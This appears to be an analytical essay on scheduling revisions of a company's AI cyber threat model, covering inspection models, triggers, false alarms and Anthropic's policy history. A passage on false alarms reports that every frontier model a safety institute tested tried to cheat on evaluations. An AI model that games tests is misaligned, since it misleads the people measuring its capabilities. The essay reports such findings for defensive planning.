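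A standby generator can break without anyone noticing until the power goes out, so its owner has to test it. In *Inspection policies*, Kaio and Osaki (1988) describe the most famous model of this problem, by Barlow, Proschan and others. In the model, a machine fails at a random time and only an inspection reveals the failure. Each inspection has a fixed cost, as does each month of undetected failure. Inspections are instant, never miss a failure and do no damage.

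*Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter with nearly the same title, derives a formula for the approximate best interval between checks of a machine with a constant failure rate. The formula is the same as the payments company's, except that the average time to failure replaces the doubling time, and the chapter notes that it has the same form as the stock-ordering rule. If an assumption fails after 4.7 months on average, a check costs $60,000 and each month of undetected failure costs $10,000, the company should check every 7.5 months. One formula describes a sudden failure and the other a gradual decline, but they agree because the average delay before the company catches up is about half an interval in both cases.

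The approximation works best when checks are much more frequent than failures, which isn't true here. The chapter's exact equation gives 5.9 months.

A full revision pays for itself only because the company's losses keep growing as it falls further behind. In the inspection model, a broken machine can't break further, so its loss stops at $10,000 a month. If the same were true of the payments company, revising every 7.5 months would cost about $13,000 a month, while never revising would cost only $10,000. Under the chapter's matching condition for minimising the long-run monthly cost, checks are worthwhile only if the monthly loss multiplied by the average time to failure exceeds the cost of a check plus a replacement. Here that product is $47,000 and the check alone costs $60,000, so the condition isn't met.

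When failures become more likely over time, inspections should become more frequent. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats inspections as a continuous rate and finds that the best rate rises with the square root of the failure rate. In one of the textbook chapter's examples, where the failure rate rises steadily, the first inspection comes after 206 units of time, and the 13th and 14th are 47 units apart. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, the payments company should recalculate its interval at every revision.

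The exact schedule is hard to compute, but the company doesn't need it. Kaio and Osaki compared the exact schedule with three simpler approximations, found that each cost less than 0.5% more, and recommend using whichever is easiest.

They also analysed inspections that sometimes miss a failure. If the probability of a miss is b, the interval should be √((1 − b)/(1 + b)) times as long. A revision that overlooks a false assumption one time in five should happen every 6.1 months instead of every 7.5. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that are both unreliable and slow, as most threat model revisions are.

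#### Retraining a model and setting prices

A machine learning model also becomes less accurate as the world changes, and its owner has to decide when to pay for retraining. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) proves a limit on how often retraining can be worthwhile, assuming only that there is a maximum difference in performance between a model and the one trained a period later. Suppose a threat model one month older costs the payments company at most $2,130 more a month, which is $10,000 divided by 4.7. The limit is then seven full revisions a year. This is far more than the formula recommends, but it rules out monthly full revisions on cost grounds without assuming that capabilities grow smoothly.

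Ricardo Reis's "Inattentive Producers" (2006) applies similar reasoning to firms that set prices. Gathering and processing information is expensive, so a firm makes a plan and ignores new information until it makes the next one. If conditions drift at random, the expected squared error in the firm's price grows in proportion to the time since the last plan. If the firm's loss is proportional to that squared error, the best interval between plans again follows a square-root rule.

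But a firm can plan for changes it expects, so only surprises cost it money. The payments company could do the same by writing its threat model for the tools it expects attackers to have midway through the interval. L would then cover only the loss from unexpected progress. If this cut L to a quarter, the company could revise half as often. However, much of the progress in the April 2026 models was unexpected, which is a reason for caution.

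A fixed interval is also a simplification. *Monetary Shocks in Models with Inattentive Producers* studies firms whose intervals can be both long and highly variable, whereas earlier models allowed only one or the other. A company might similarly wait longer to revise its threat model in a quiet period than after a surprise.

#### FlipIt, a game against an attacker

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which the attacker also chooses when to act. A defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any time, but each move subtracts a fixed amount from that player's score, and neither can see who is in control without making a move.

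Suppose the attacker and defender both move at regular intervals, and the defender moves at least as often as the attacker. The attacker takes over at a random point between two of the defender's moves and keeps control until the defender's next move. The defender's best interval is √(2 × cost of a move × attacker's interval), with the cost measured in months of control. A partial revision costs $10,000, the same as one month without control. If attackers take over every 4.7 months, the defender should therefore move every √(2 × 1 × 4.7) ≈ 3.1 months, the same interval as in the payments company's formula.

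A full revision takes effort equal in value to six months of control, so the defender should stop making full revisions unless the attacker moves less than once every 12 months. This agrees with the inspection model, and in both cases the reason is that a defender who has completely lost control can't lose any more.

Van Dijk and colleagues advise defenders to make their moves cheaper. Under the payments company's formula, cutting the cost of a full revision by three quarters would let the company revise twice as often and halve its total monthly cost, from $16,000 to $8,000.

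They also warn against a fixed schedule, because an attacker who learns when the defender last moved can take control right after each move and keep it for most of the interval. Random intervals remove this advantage. The warning matters a lot for changing passwords but less for revising threat models, because attackers rarely know when a revision happens and AI developers don't time their releases around it. In the game, a defender who moves fast enough can also make the attacker give up, but this result doesn't carry over to threat models because no revision schedule will stop AI models from improving.

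In the original game, a player has to pay for a full move to find out who is in control. *FlipThem* describes a later version, which Pham and Cid used to study regular security assessments, where players can test this first. The payments company could similarly check its assumptions register for a few hundred dollars before deciding whether to spend $60,000.

### The limit set by warning time

The cost formula accepts that some defences will be late if the savings are large enough. Warning time sets a deadline instead. Suppose a tester sees a new capability in a restricted model on 1 January, and criminals can use it without safeguards from 1 May. The company needs one month for a full revision and two to install a defence, so it must start the revision by 1 February. In general:

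longest acceptable wait = warning time − revision time − response time

AISI's comparison of open and closed models put the warning time at four to seven months. Two newer results fit that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index six to seven months behind closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) shows that an open-weight model whose weights came out in November performs about as well as a closed model from June, five months earlier. With four months of warning, the company can wait 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 month before it starts a full revision, and with seven months of warning it can wait four months.

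The actual wait depends on when the capability appears. If a tester reports it just after a revision starts, too late to be included, the company waits a whole interval for the next one. To be sure of having a defence in time, the company therefore needs an interval no longer than the longest acceptable wait. A full revision every 7.5 months doesn't meet this standard under either warning time. If a capability is equally likely to appear at any point in the interval, the results are:

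| Warning time | Longest acceptable wait | Chance the defence is in time | Average delay | Worst delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 13% | 2.8 months | 6.5 months |
| 7 months | 4 months | 53% | 0.8 months | 3.5 months |

The average counts a defence that is in time as zero months late.

If a capability would make a ruinous loss likely during the delay, the company should meet the deadline even if the cost formula recommends a longer interval. The formula uses averages, which suits losses that a company can absorb. A company with $5 million in reserves wouldn't survive a $20 million theft to benefit from years with lower losses.

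For ordinary losses, the formula should usually set the revision interval. Monthly full revisions would cost about $61,000 a month, $45,000 more than revising every 7.5 months, and would take up all of the team's time. The extra $45,000 is far too much to spend to avoid an average delay of 2.8 months at $10,000 a month.

Partial revisions make the deadline much cheaper to meet. Each takes a week, so with four months of warning the company can wait about 1.8 months before starting one. Partial revisions at that interval cost about $7,500 a month, only $1,000 more than the cheapest partial schedule. The company could therefore list the few assumptions whose failure would be ruinous and re-examine those every seven or eight weeks, while using the cost formula to schedule full revisions.

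Frequent partial revisions still protect only against failures the team thought to list. The schedule also leaves no spare time if the warning is shorter than four months. The company can avoid most of the remaining delay by starting a revision as soon as a tester reports the capability, instead of waiting for the next scheduled date.

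## Choosing events that trigger an early revision

Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe couldn't agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally thought that substantive changes in the evidence, not just fixed dates, should prompt updates. In their view, updating only on fixed dates risks too few updates when AI is changing quickly and wasted work when it isn't. The events they might act on include the release of a much more capable model, a report of a new kind of attack campaign, a new test result and the failure of a core assumption.

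Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) see a danger in waiting for such events. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI developers and gave Google DeepMind 10% for how often it commits to testing its models. DeepMind promises a risk assessment when it first releases a model, and another if a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." Stelling and colleagues object that testing shouldn't depend on noticing jumps, because a jump may be too large for the safeguards by the time anyone notices it. They would prefer frequent tests at regular intervals.

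This objection applies most directly to a developer, which may have nothing to notice until it runs a test. The payments company relies on other people's tests, but it has a similar problem because it needs three months after noticing a step to revise its threat model and install a defence.

Neither source recommends triggers alone. The workshop's participants objected only to using a calendar by itself, and Stelling and colleagues gave their one perfect score for testing frequency to Anthropic, whose policy combined fixed intervals with a trigger based on computing power. (Anthropic has since moved to a risk report every three to six months, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to such policies.)

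### The cost of reacting to every step

Suppose AI capabilities step up at random times, once every m months on average, and each step costs the payments company $10,000 a month until a full revision deals with it. A full revision costs $60,000. For simplicity, assume that the company notices every step at once and that revisions take no time.

If the company revises after every step, it never has an unaddressed one. It pays $60,000 every m months, or 60,000/m a month.

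If revisions follow a calendar, an average of t/m steps have occurred t months after the last revision. The square-root rule therefore applies, with m in place of the doubling time, and the lowest possible cost is √(2 × 60,000 × 10,000 / m) a month.

If an organization revises its threat model after every second capability step, it makes one revision every 2m months, at a cost of 60,000. The first step in each pair waits m months on average for the second, which costs another 10,000m. The total for each pair is 60,000 + 10,000m, or 30,000/m + 5,000 a month.

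| Average gap between steps | Revise after every step | Best calendar | Revise after every second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $10,000 | $14,100 | $10,000 |
| 3 months | $20,000 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 months | $30,000 | $24,500 | $20,000 |

Revising after every step becomes less worthwhile as steps come closer together, because each revision stays current for less time. Skipping the first of two revisions saves $60,000 but costs $10,000 for each month until the second step. These amounts are equal when the steps are six months apart. If the steps were only two months apart, the company would spend $60,000 on the first revision to avoid a $20,000 loss.

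Scheduled revisions work better when steps come quickly, because one revision can cover several steps. Halving the gap between steps doubles the cost of revising after every step but raises the cost of the best schedule by only 41%. Schedules work less well when steps come slowly, because revisions happen whether or not there has been a new step. At an average of one step every six months, the best schedule is a revision every 8.5 months, and about one revision in four would have no new step to address.

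Waiting for the second step costs no more than either of the other two rules in every row. At one step every two months, waiting for a third step would also cost $20,000, and if steps came faster than that, waiting for the third would be better than waiting for the second.

Reacting to every step is even less attractive than it looks in the table, because a full revision takes a month. If steps came every two months on average, the team would spend half its time on revisions, and each revision would have a 39% chance of being interrupted by another step.

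If a $10,000 partial revision is enough to deal with a step, skipping it pays only when the next step is less than a month away. The company can respond to each step with a partial revision and do a full one after every second step to look for problems that the partial ones missed. If the first step could lead to a ruinous loss, the company shouldn't wait for the second before doing a full revision.

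### How to write a trigger

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers tied to observable indicators. For example, they say that planners who assume the most advanced AI is still a long way off should rethink if AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

Both example events could undermine a named assumption, but they need more detail. For the software example, a planner would have to specify which projects count and how often a system must succeed. The research example includes a number, but outsiders can't easily measure it. Sarma and colleagues say that AI companies are best placed to track research automation and may be reluctant to share what they find. Both examples also omit who should watch for the event and how quickly that person must act.

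The payments company can start from its assumptions register, which says that an open-weight model matching the April 2026 models on a cyber range would overturn the eight-hour assumption. "Matching" is ambiguous. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the first version of that model completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, whereas the later version completed it in six. A better trigger would be:

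- **Event:** AISI reports that an open-weight model has completed The Last Ones at least once in ten attempts.
- **Assumption in doubt:** criminals' tools can't do an eight-hour intrusion task unaided.
- **Owner:** the company's threat analyst.
- **Deadline:** the analyst checks the report within two working days and, if it holds up, starts a partial revision within a week.

The threshold is one success rather than three because chance strongly affects the result of ten attempts. A model that succeeds 30% of the time would get fewer than three successes in 38% of such tests, but at least one in 97% of them. The lower threshold also gives a model that succeeds only 5% of the time a 40% chance of setting off the trigger, which is acceptable because the analyst's check takes little effort.

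A threshold should also stay fixed while the best models improve. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, trailed the leading US closed models on cyber tasks. The payments company can't tell from that finding whether its assumption still holds, because a model can trail the leaders and still be good enough to break it. AISI later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed model from June, a result that would probably have triggered an early revision.

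The owner needs access to the evidence and the authority to start work. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about risk models, where monitoring depends on who can see the information and who has the mandate and resources to act on it. At the payments company, an analyst who must wait for next month's budget meeting can't meet a one-week deadline.

#### Leaving time to respond

If a trigger goes off only after an assumption has failed, the defence will be late. Suppose the company needs three months to build a new defence and wants it working before open-weight models reach a time horizon of eight hours. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(3/4.7), or 1.56, in three months. The company should therefore set the trigger at a horizon of 8 / 1.56, or about five hours.

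DeepMind's policy uses the same idea. Its "alert thresholds" are meant to flag a dangerous capability that a model may reach before the next risk assessment. Stelling and colleagues complain that the policy doesn't specify how large this safety buffer is.

A buffer works only if progress is fairly smooth. One release could take open-weight models from four hours to ten, passing both thresholds at once. The company therefore needs a second trigger based on restricted models, which usually reach a given level months earlier. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to demonstrated capabilities rather than wait for widespread use, though they add that real-world barriers affect how much a demonstration matters. When a restricted model reaches eight hours, the company should start work on the defence, so that it is running before an open-weight model reaches the same level.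 AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of recent open-weight models, so the company shouldn't count on model refusals to give it extra time.

#### Watching each part of an attack

In their paper on cyber risk thresholds, Jackson and colleagues recommend splitting a threshold into parts that a team can monitor together, and linking each part to several threat scenarios. They warn that focusing on unlikely, dramatic events can hide smaller changes that shift the balance between attackers and defenders sooner. A company could miss those changes if its only trigger were "an AI steals money from a well-defended bank without human help."

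The payments company's breach calculation is already divided into four stages, and its register lists an observation to watch for in each. Several of these observations come from the company's own records, so they can also reveal a change that no public tester has reported.

#### Committing to a revision, not a response

Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI systems have passed professional exams and outgrown tests that researchers expected to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They argue that people struggle to choose thresholds in advance, dispute what crossing one means, and can't foresee the right response.

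This is a good reason not to write "if a model completes the range, buy product X," but it is a weaker objection to a trigger that only starts a revision. The payments company only needs to agree in advance that somebody will examine a new capability, and it can decide how to respond afterwards.

### False alarms

Sometimes a test result suggests a capability step that hasn't happened, because a model that exploits a flaw in the test can appear to have a skill it lacks. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If a model tries to cheat in 10% of runs, there is a 65% chance that it will try at least once in ten runs. Not every attempt succeeds, but a trigger that needs only one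 success can clearly be set off this way. The analyst should check whether the testers looked for cheating and how they counted it.

Estimates can also change when the models haven't. When METR introduced a new set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A company that compared a new model's score on the new tasks with an old model's score on the old ones could have mistaken the effect of the new tasks for a sudden advance.

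METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that the choice of analysis can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, even when the tasks stay the same. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%. Correcting for errors in the human task times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR was very unsure of this figure. A model with a reported horizon of just over five hours could therefore have a true horizon nearer three. The payments company should compare results only from the same test with the same settings, and treat a result that narrowly crosses the threshold as a reason to check further.

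The company can work out how many false alarms to accept. If it does a full revision every 7.5 months, a step that arrives at a random time goes unaddressed for 3.75 months on average, which costs $37,500. A $10,000 partial revision that deals with the step immediately is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 10,000 / 37,500, or about 27%. The analyst's first check might cost $500. Acting on a real alarm saves $27,500 after paying for the partial revision, so the check is worthwhile if the chance exceeds about 2%. The analyst should therefore check almost every alarm but start a partial revision only for those with at least a 27% chance of being real.

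### Missed steps

A trigger tied to model releases can also miss an improvement without anyone noticing. AISI noted that Mythos Preview improved between two versions without a new model release, so a trigger should name a result, such as the first completion of a range, rather than a product. The Last Ones alone is weak evidence of that improvement, since two equally good versions would show a rise at least as large as the one from three to six about 18% of the time. But the later version was also the first to complete Cooling Tower.

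A model can also become more useful to attackers without a new version. In October 2024 AISI listed events that might call for fresh testing, including a new tool connected to a model, a higher limit on how much text it can handle, and outside developments such as new software for running AI agents or new ways to get past safeguards. The payments company can't investigate every software release, but it can ask its analyst to watch for reports that an existing model now does much better on a test the company follows.

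A low limit on computing power, such as AISI's token cap, can also hide a step in capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit changes both the measured capability and how fast it appears to improve. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, success rates rose by up to 25%. If the company uses a capped test as a trigger, it should lower the threshold or add a second test with a higher limit.

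#### Tests that have become too easy

A trigger may never go off if its threshold is higher than the test can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so a trigger set at 20 hours would depend on an unreliable measurement.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a forum post, reports that by early 2026 the leading models could reliably complete all but about a dozen of METR's tasks. Once a model completes nearly every task, its score shows its minimum ability but gives little information about what it still can't do. So if the model doesn't reach a higher threshold on that test, that isn't evidence that the company's assumption is safe.

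If a model completes nearly all of a test's hardest tasks, the company can treat that alone as a trigger for an early revision. It should assume that the model has crossed the threshold until a harder test suggests otherwise. Results on AISI's narrow cyber tasks would have triggered a revision in April. The company should expect to replace its tests regularly, since Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years.

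#### Unreleased and untested models

Triggers based on public information can't detect a capability that a developer keeps private. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models. GPT-5.5, one of the two models behind the April jumps, was among the recent models without an estimate when METR updated its page in May 2026. A company that followed only METR would have had no result for it. Following several testers reduces the risk of missing a model but doesn't remove it.

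Testing also takes time, as METR needs at least one to two weeks for each evaluation. With four months of warning, the payments company can wait only one month before it starts a full revision, so a two-week evaluation could use up half of that month. The analyst should count the warning time from when the model first showed the capability, if that date is known, not from when the report came out.

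### Using a calendar as a backstop

A fixed schedule protects the company when its triggers fail. Suppose capability steps arrive once every three months on average, and the company does a full revision after every second step it notices. Each full revision also finds any steps the company missed. The table compares this rule with a fixed schedule and with a combination of the two. Under the combined rule, the company does a full revision when it notices a second step or 7.5 months after the last full revision, whichever comes first.

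| Rule | Monthly cost if it notices every step | Monthly cost if it misses half |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| After every second step it notices | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Second step noticed or 7.5 months | $16,600 | $18,500 |

With perfect information, the backstop adds $1,600 a month because the company sometimes revises before it needs to. If the company misses half the steps, the backstop saves $6,500 a month. Without it, full revisions would be 12 months apart on average, about one gap in five would last longer than 18 months, and missed steps would keep adding to the loss. The company can't tell from its triggers alone whether a quiet year means slow progress or bad triggers, so $1,600 a month seems a reasonable price for protection against missed steps.

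A full revision should restart the 7.5-month interval, whether the revision was scheduled or triggered by an event. A partial revision shouldn't, because it leaves most of the threat model unexamined. The more frequent checks on assumptions that would be ruinous if wrong continue either way.

The company can also use the triggers to tell when its revision schedule is out of date. If real steps start arriving every two months instead of every three, the best interval for a fixed schedule falls from six months to 4.9, and the company should shorten its backstop as well.

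## Revision schedules that AI developers and regulators have adopted

AI developers also have to decide how often to revise their threat models, because each improvement in their AI models changes what an attacker could do with them. Anthropic's rules are the easiest to learn from because the company has changed them repeatedly since 2023 and usually explained why. They are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. The payments company faces much smaller potential losses, but it also has to choose whether to revise on a fixed schedule, in response to triggers, or both.

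### Anthropic's first schedule

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*. Effective compute is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in technique. If a better technique halves the computing power needed for the same result, a model trained using that technique and the original amount of computing power has twice the effective compute.

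The compute rule covered training and could require tests partway through. The three-month rule covered later improvements, such as fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and better tools.

Anthropic chose the fourfold step together with a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would raise an alarm at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that fell just short of the alarm level at one test would be at about two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next, after a fourfold increase. That test would raise the alarm, leaving room for another 1.5-fold increase while the tests run. If Anthropic tested only after every tenfold increase, a model could pass the dangerous level between tests. The payments company used the same reasoning when it set a trigger at five hours to protect an assumption that fails at eight.

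Anthropic also counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because it expected a model with a 10% success rate to be easy to improve. The payments company's cyber range trigger has the same threshold.

Anthropic committed in advance to when it would test its models. It also committed to first pause training and analyse the risk if a model triggered a warning in those tests before the next level of safeguards was ready.

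### Why three months became six

Anthropic's three-month testing interval lasted about a year. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that it finished one round of tests three days late, which gave its teams time to improve the tests. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work.

The quality of the tests seems to have been a bigger problem than the three-day delay. Some tests lacked basic methods for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to provide the sixfold buffer. It judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. According to the policy's change log, the three-month interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods.

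The new rules also changed what triggered a comprehensive assessment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a quick preliminary assessment came first. A comprehensive one followed if the model's gains on automated tests were equivalent to a fourfold increase in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could also order one. Anthropic measured the accumulated improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect.

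Anthropic promised to carry out the preliminary assessments "routinely" but set no date for them. A six-month limit is weaker if nobody has to check on a particular day whether it has passed.

#### When a slower, better check is worthwhile

A longer interval between rounds of testing can be worthwhile if it makes each round more reliable. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at a random time, and each round has the same chance of missing it. The first round after it appears comes half an interval later on average, and each miss delays detection by another full interval.

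| Chance that a round misses the capability | Average delay, testing every 3 months | Average delay, testing every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5 months | 3.0 months |
| 10% | 1.8 months | 3.7 months |
| 33% | 3.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 50% | 4.5 months | 9.0 months |

If careful six-month rounds miss 10% of capabilities, hurried three-month rounds still find capabilities sooner unless they miss more than about 42%.

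Two other arguments favor the longer interval. Testing every three months takes twice as many rounds. The table also depends on the assumption that each round is an independent chance to find the capability, but a team that leaves out the same method every time may keep missing the same thing. In that case, the team would do better to spend the time improving its tests, since more frequent rounds wouldn't help.

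Anthropic's explanation is good evidence that a short interval can strain a specialist team. It doesn't include miss rates, so readers can't tell from it whether the change led to earlier or later discovery, and they can tell little about how much risk the longer interval added. For the payments company, a full revision takes a month, so revising every three months would take a third of the team's time even if nothing went wrong.

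### Risk Reports every three to six months

By early 2026, Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its models were below its thresholds. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to report on the risk of sabotage by every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) introduced Risk Reports, which combine test results, threat models and safeguards into an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic committed to publishing one every three to six months, whether or not it had released a new model. It also committed to publishing a discussion of what had changed in two cases:

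- when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than any in the latest Risk Report
- within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company posed significant risks beyond those of its public models

Anthropic (2026) said that capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

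A slow revision can therefore be out of date by the time it is finished. The payments company's one-month revision is short compared with a 4.7-month doubling time, but during a five-month study, attackers' tools would become about twice as capable.

### Changes to the off-cycle rules

Anthropic changed the off-cycle rules again on 26 May 2026, in Version 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to the change log in Version 3.4 (2026), effective 8 July, the May update refined the approach to off-cycle updates on individual models. The log gives no further detail about that change and lists no such change for July, so the differences between the February and July wording probably date from May.

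The main difference is the comparison that triggers an update. In February, Anthropic compared a new public model with those in the latest Risk Report. By July, it compared the new model with every model whose relevant risks it had publicly analysed, including in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safety.

Suppose the Risk Report covers model A. Model B is significantly more capable than A, so Anthropic analyses it in a system card. Model C is only slightly more capable than B. The February rule would require another discussion for C because it is significantly more capable than A. The July rule would not, because B already has a published analysis.

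This saves repeated work, and the payments company could use the same rule. After a partial revision, it should compare the next tool with the one it has just examined, not with the one in its last full revision. But the rule depends on the quality of the earlier analysis. If the company examined B carelessly, nothing in the rule prompts it to look again at C.

The July wording for internal models is also narrower, requiring an off-cycle analysis only for risks from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) or from automated research and development. The February wording covered significant risks related to any of the policy's capability thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons.

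Version 3.4 added a *coverage date*, so a Risk Report now describes Anthropic's models and activities on a stated date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic said this would make it easier to produce a thorough report without adding recent changes at short notice.

| Anthropic's policy | Calendar | Triggers | Work required | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Every 3 months | Fourfold increase in effective compute | Tests for the next level of danger | Board receives the results |
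| October 2024 | 6 months of accumulated improvements | Fourfold increase, or the responsible officer's decision | Comprehensive assessment | Internal critics and outside experts give input |
| February 2026 | Every 3 to 6 months | Much more capable public model, or riskier internal model | Risk Report on schedule, discussion of changes after a trigger | Chief executive and responsible officer approve, with outside review in limited cases |
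| July 2026 | Every 3 to 6 months | The same events, compared with all publicly analysed models | Risk Report on schedule, analysis of one model after a trigger | As in February, but a governance trust can also demand outside review |

The trust in the last row is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint members of the company's board. It gained the power to request outside reviews in April 2026.

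### What the first two Risk Reports show

Anthropic published the first Risk Report in February 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the second came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. Anthropic therefore used almost all of the six months allowed between reports and all 30 days allowed between the coverage date and publication. A team that allows itself a range should expect to finish near the upper limit and choose that limit accordingly.

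The two allowances are also cumulative. If the next report takes another six months, the August report's evidence will be seven months old when it appears. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, capabilities grow 2.8 times in seven months, compared with 2.4 times in six.

A month's delay can matter more when a new model is released during it. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about the August report, notes that the coverage date fell before the release of Claude Opus 5. The commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that a month-old coverage date would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed "quite a while". Capabilities on a smooth curve grow by only about 16% in a month, but if progress comes in jumps, a report can miss a whole jump, and readers need an off-cycle analysis or a system card to cover it.

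The second report changed Anthropic's conclusions. According to The Next Web, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic harm and downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. This is some evidence that the revision was worth doing, because repeating the assessment would waste money if the conclusions never changed.

The report also disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. This lapse must have begun by September 2025, months before the first Risk Report. Regular reporting therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will find and disclose a problem within one reporting interval, especially if the problem is in an area the company isn't checking.

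Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a report even when it is published on schedule. In its February report, which it published on time, Anthropic said the risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim and found significant problems with the rigour of the argument.

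None of this shows whether revising threat models more often would have prevented harm. Anthropic has tried several schedules, but its models, tests and safeguards changed at the same time, and nobody ran the old schedule alongside the new one. The harms are also rare enough that even a bad schedule might go years without a visible failure.

### Other developers and legal requirements

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. Similar policies can have different schedules. For example, the DeepMind policy that Stelling and colleagues criticised relied mainly on events rather than regular tests.

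These voluntary policies have also influenced the law. Anthropic says that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU's AI Act have started to require the most advanced developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. According to Williams and Freund, SB 53 mandates quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, whose contents appear broadly consistent with those of Anthropic's Risk Reports. A quarterly interval is at the short end of the range Anthropic chose for itself.

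The EU's Code of Practice provides for a yearly assessment of a developer's whole framework, separate reports on individual models, and lighter checks during development. The payments company similarly combines full and partial revisions, revising its method less often than the facts most likely to change.

A legal deadline is harder to move than a voluntary one. Anthropic can revise its voluntary policy if it consults the trust, gets its board's approval, and publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. It describes its legal compliance in a separate document, so changing the voluntary schedule doesn't affect what the law requires.

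But a legal deadline is a poor guide to how often another organisation should revise its threat model. Quarterly reports let a government follow several developers at once, and the government doesn't pay for the work. The payments company pays for its own revisions and bears most of the losses from an outdated threat model, so its cost formula gives a longer interval for full revisions.

### Periodic and rolling plans

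So far, the payments company has planned to revise its whole threat model at once. In audit planning, this is a *periodic* approach, in which auditors set a plan for a fixed period, carry it out and start again. In a *rolling* approach, they keep updating the plan and work on one part at a time. A company can also combine the two by fixing the main dates and adjusting the plan between them.

Suppose the payments company divides its threat model into five equal parts and revises one part every 1.5 months for $12,000, instead of revising the whole model every 7.5 months for $60,000. It still revises each part every 7.5 months, so the yearly cost and the average age of the information stay the same.

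| | Periodic plan | Rolling plan |
|---|---|---|
| Work | One month every 7.5 months | About four working days every 1.5 months |
| Staleness cost at its lowest | $0 a month | $6,400 a month |
| Staleness cost at its highest | $16,000 a month | $9,600 a month |
| Average staleness cost | $8,000 a month | $8,000 a month |

The figures assume that the five parts contribute equally to the loss and that the loss rises in a straight line.

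The company can staff a periodic revision by hiring consultants for a month or taking people off other projects. A rolling plan needs someone who knows the threat model and has time for it all year, but it avoids the rush that led Anthropic to lengthen its interval. The rolling plan also has more starts and stops, so if preparing each part adds $2,000, it costs about $1,300 a month more.

A single rise in AI capability can affect every part of a threat model at once. If a team then updates only the first stage of an attack, the last stage may keep its old estimate for another six months. The overall likelihood is the product of the stages' likelihoods, so the team would report a series of modest increases and take months to reach the correct figure.

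The payments company should therefore update its assumptions about attackers' tools for all the stages together, in a partial revision. It can use a rolling plan for the parts that depend mainly on its own systems, such as its bank connections or the records it keeps with a cloud provider, because changes to these are more likely to affect one part at a time.

### Do flexible schedules weaken commitments?

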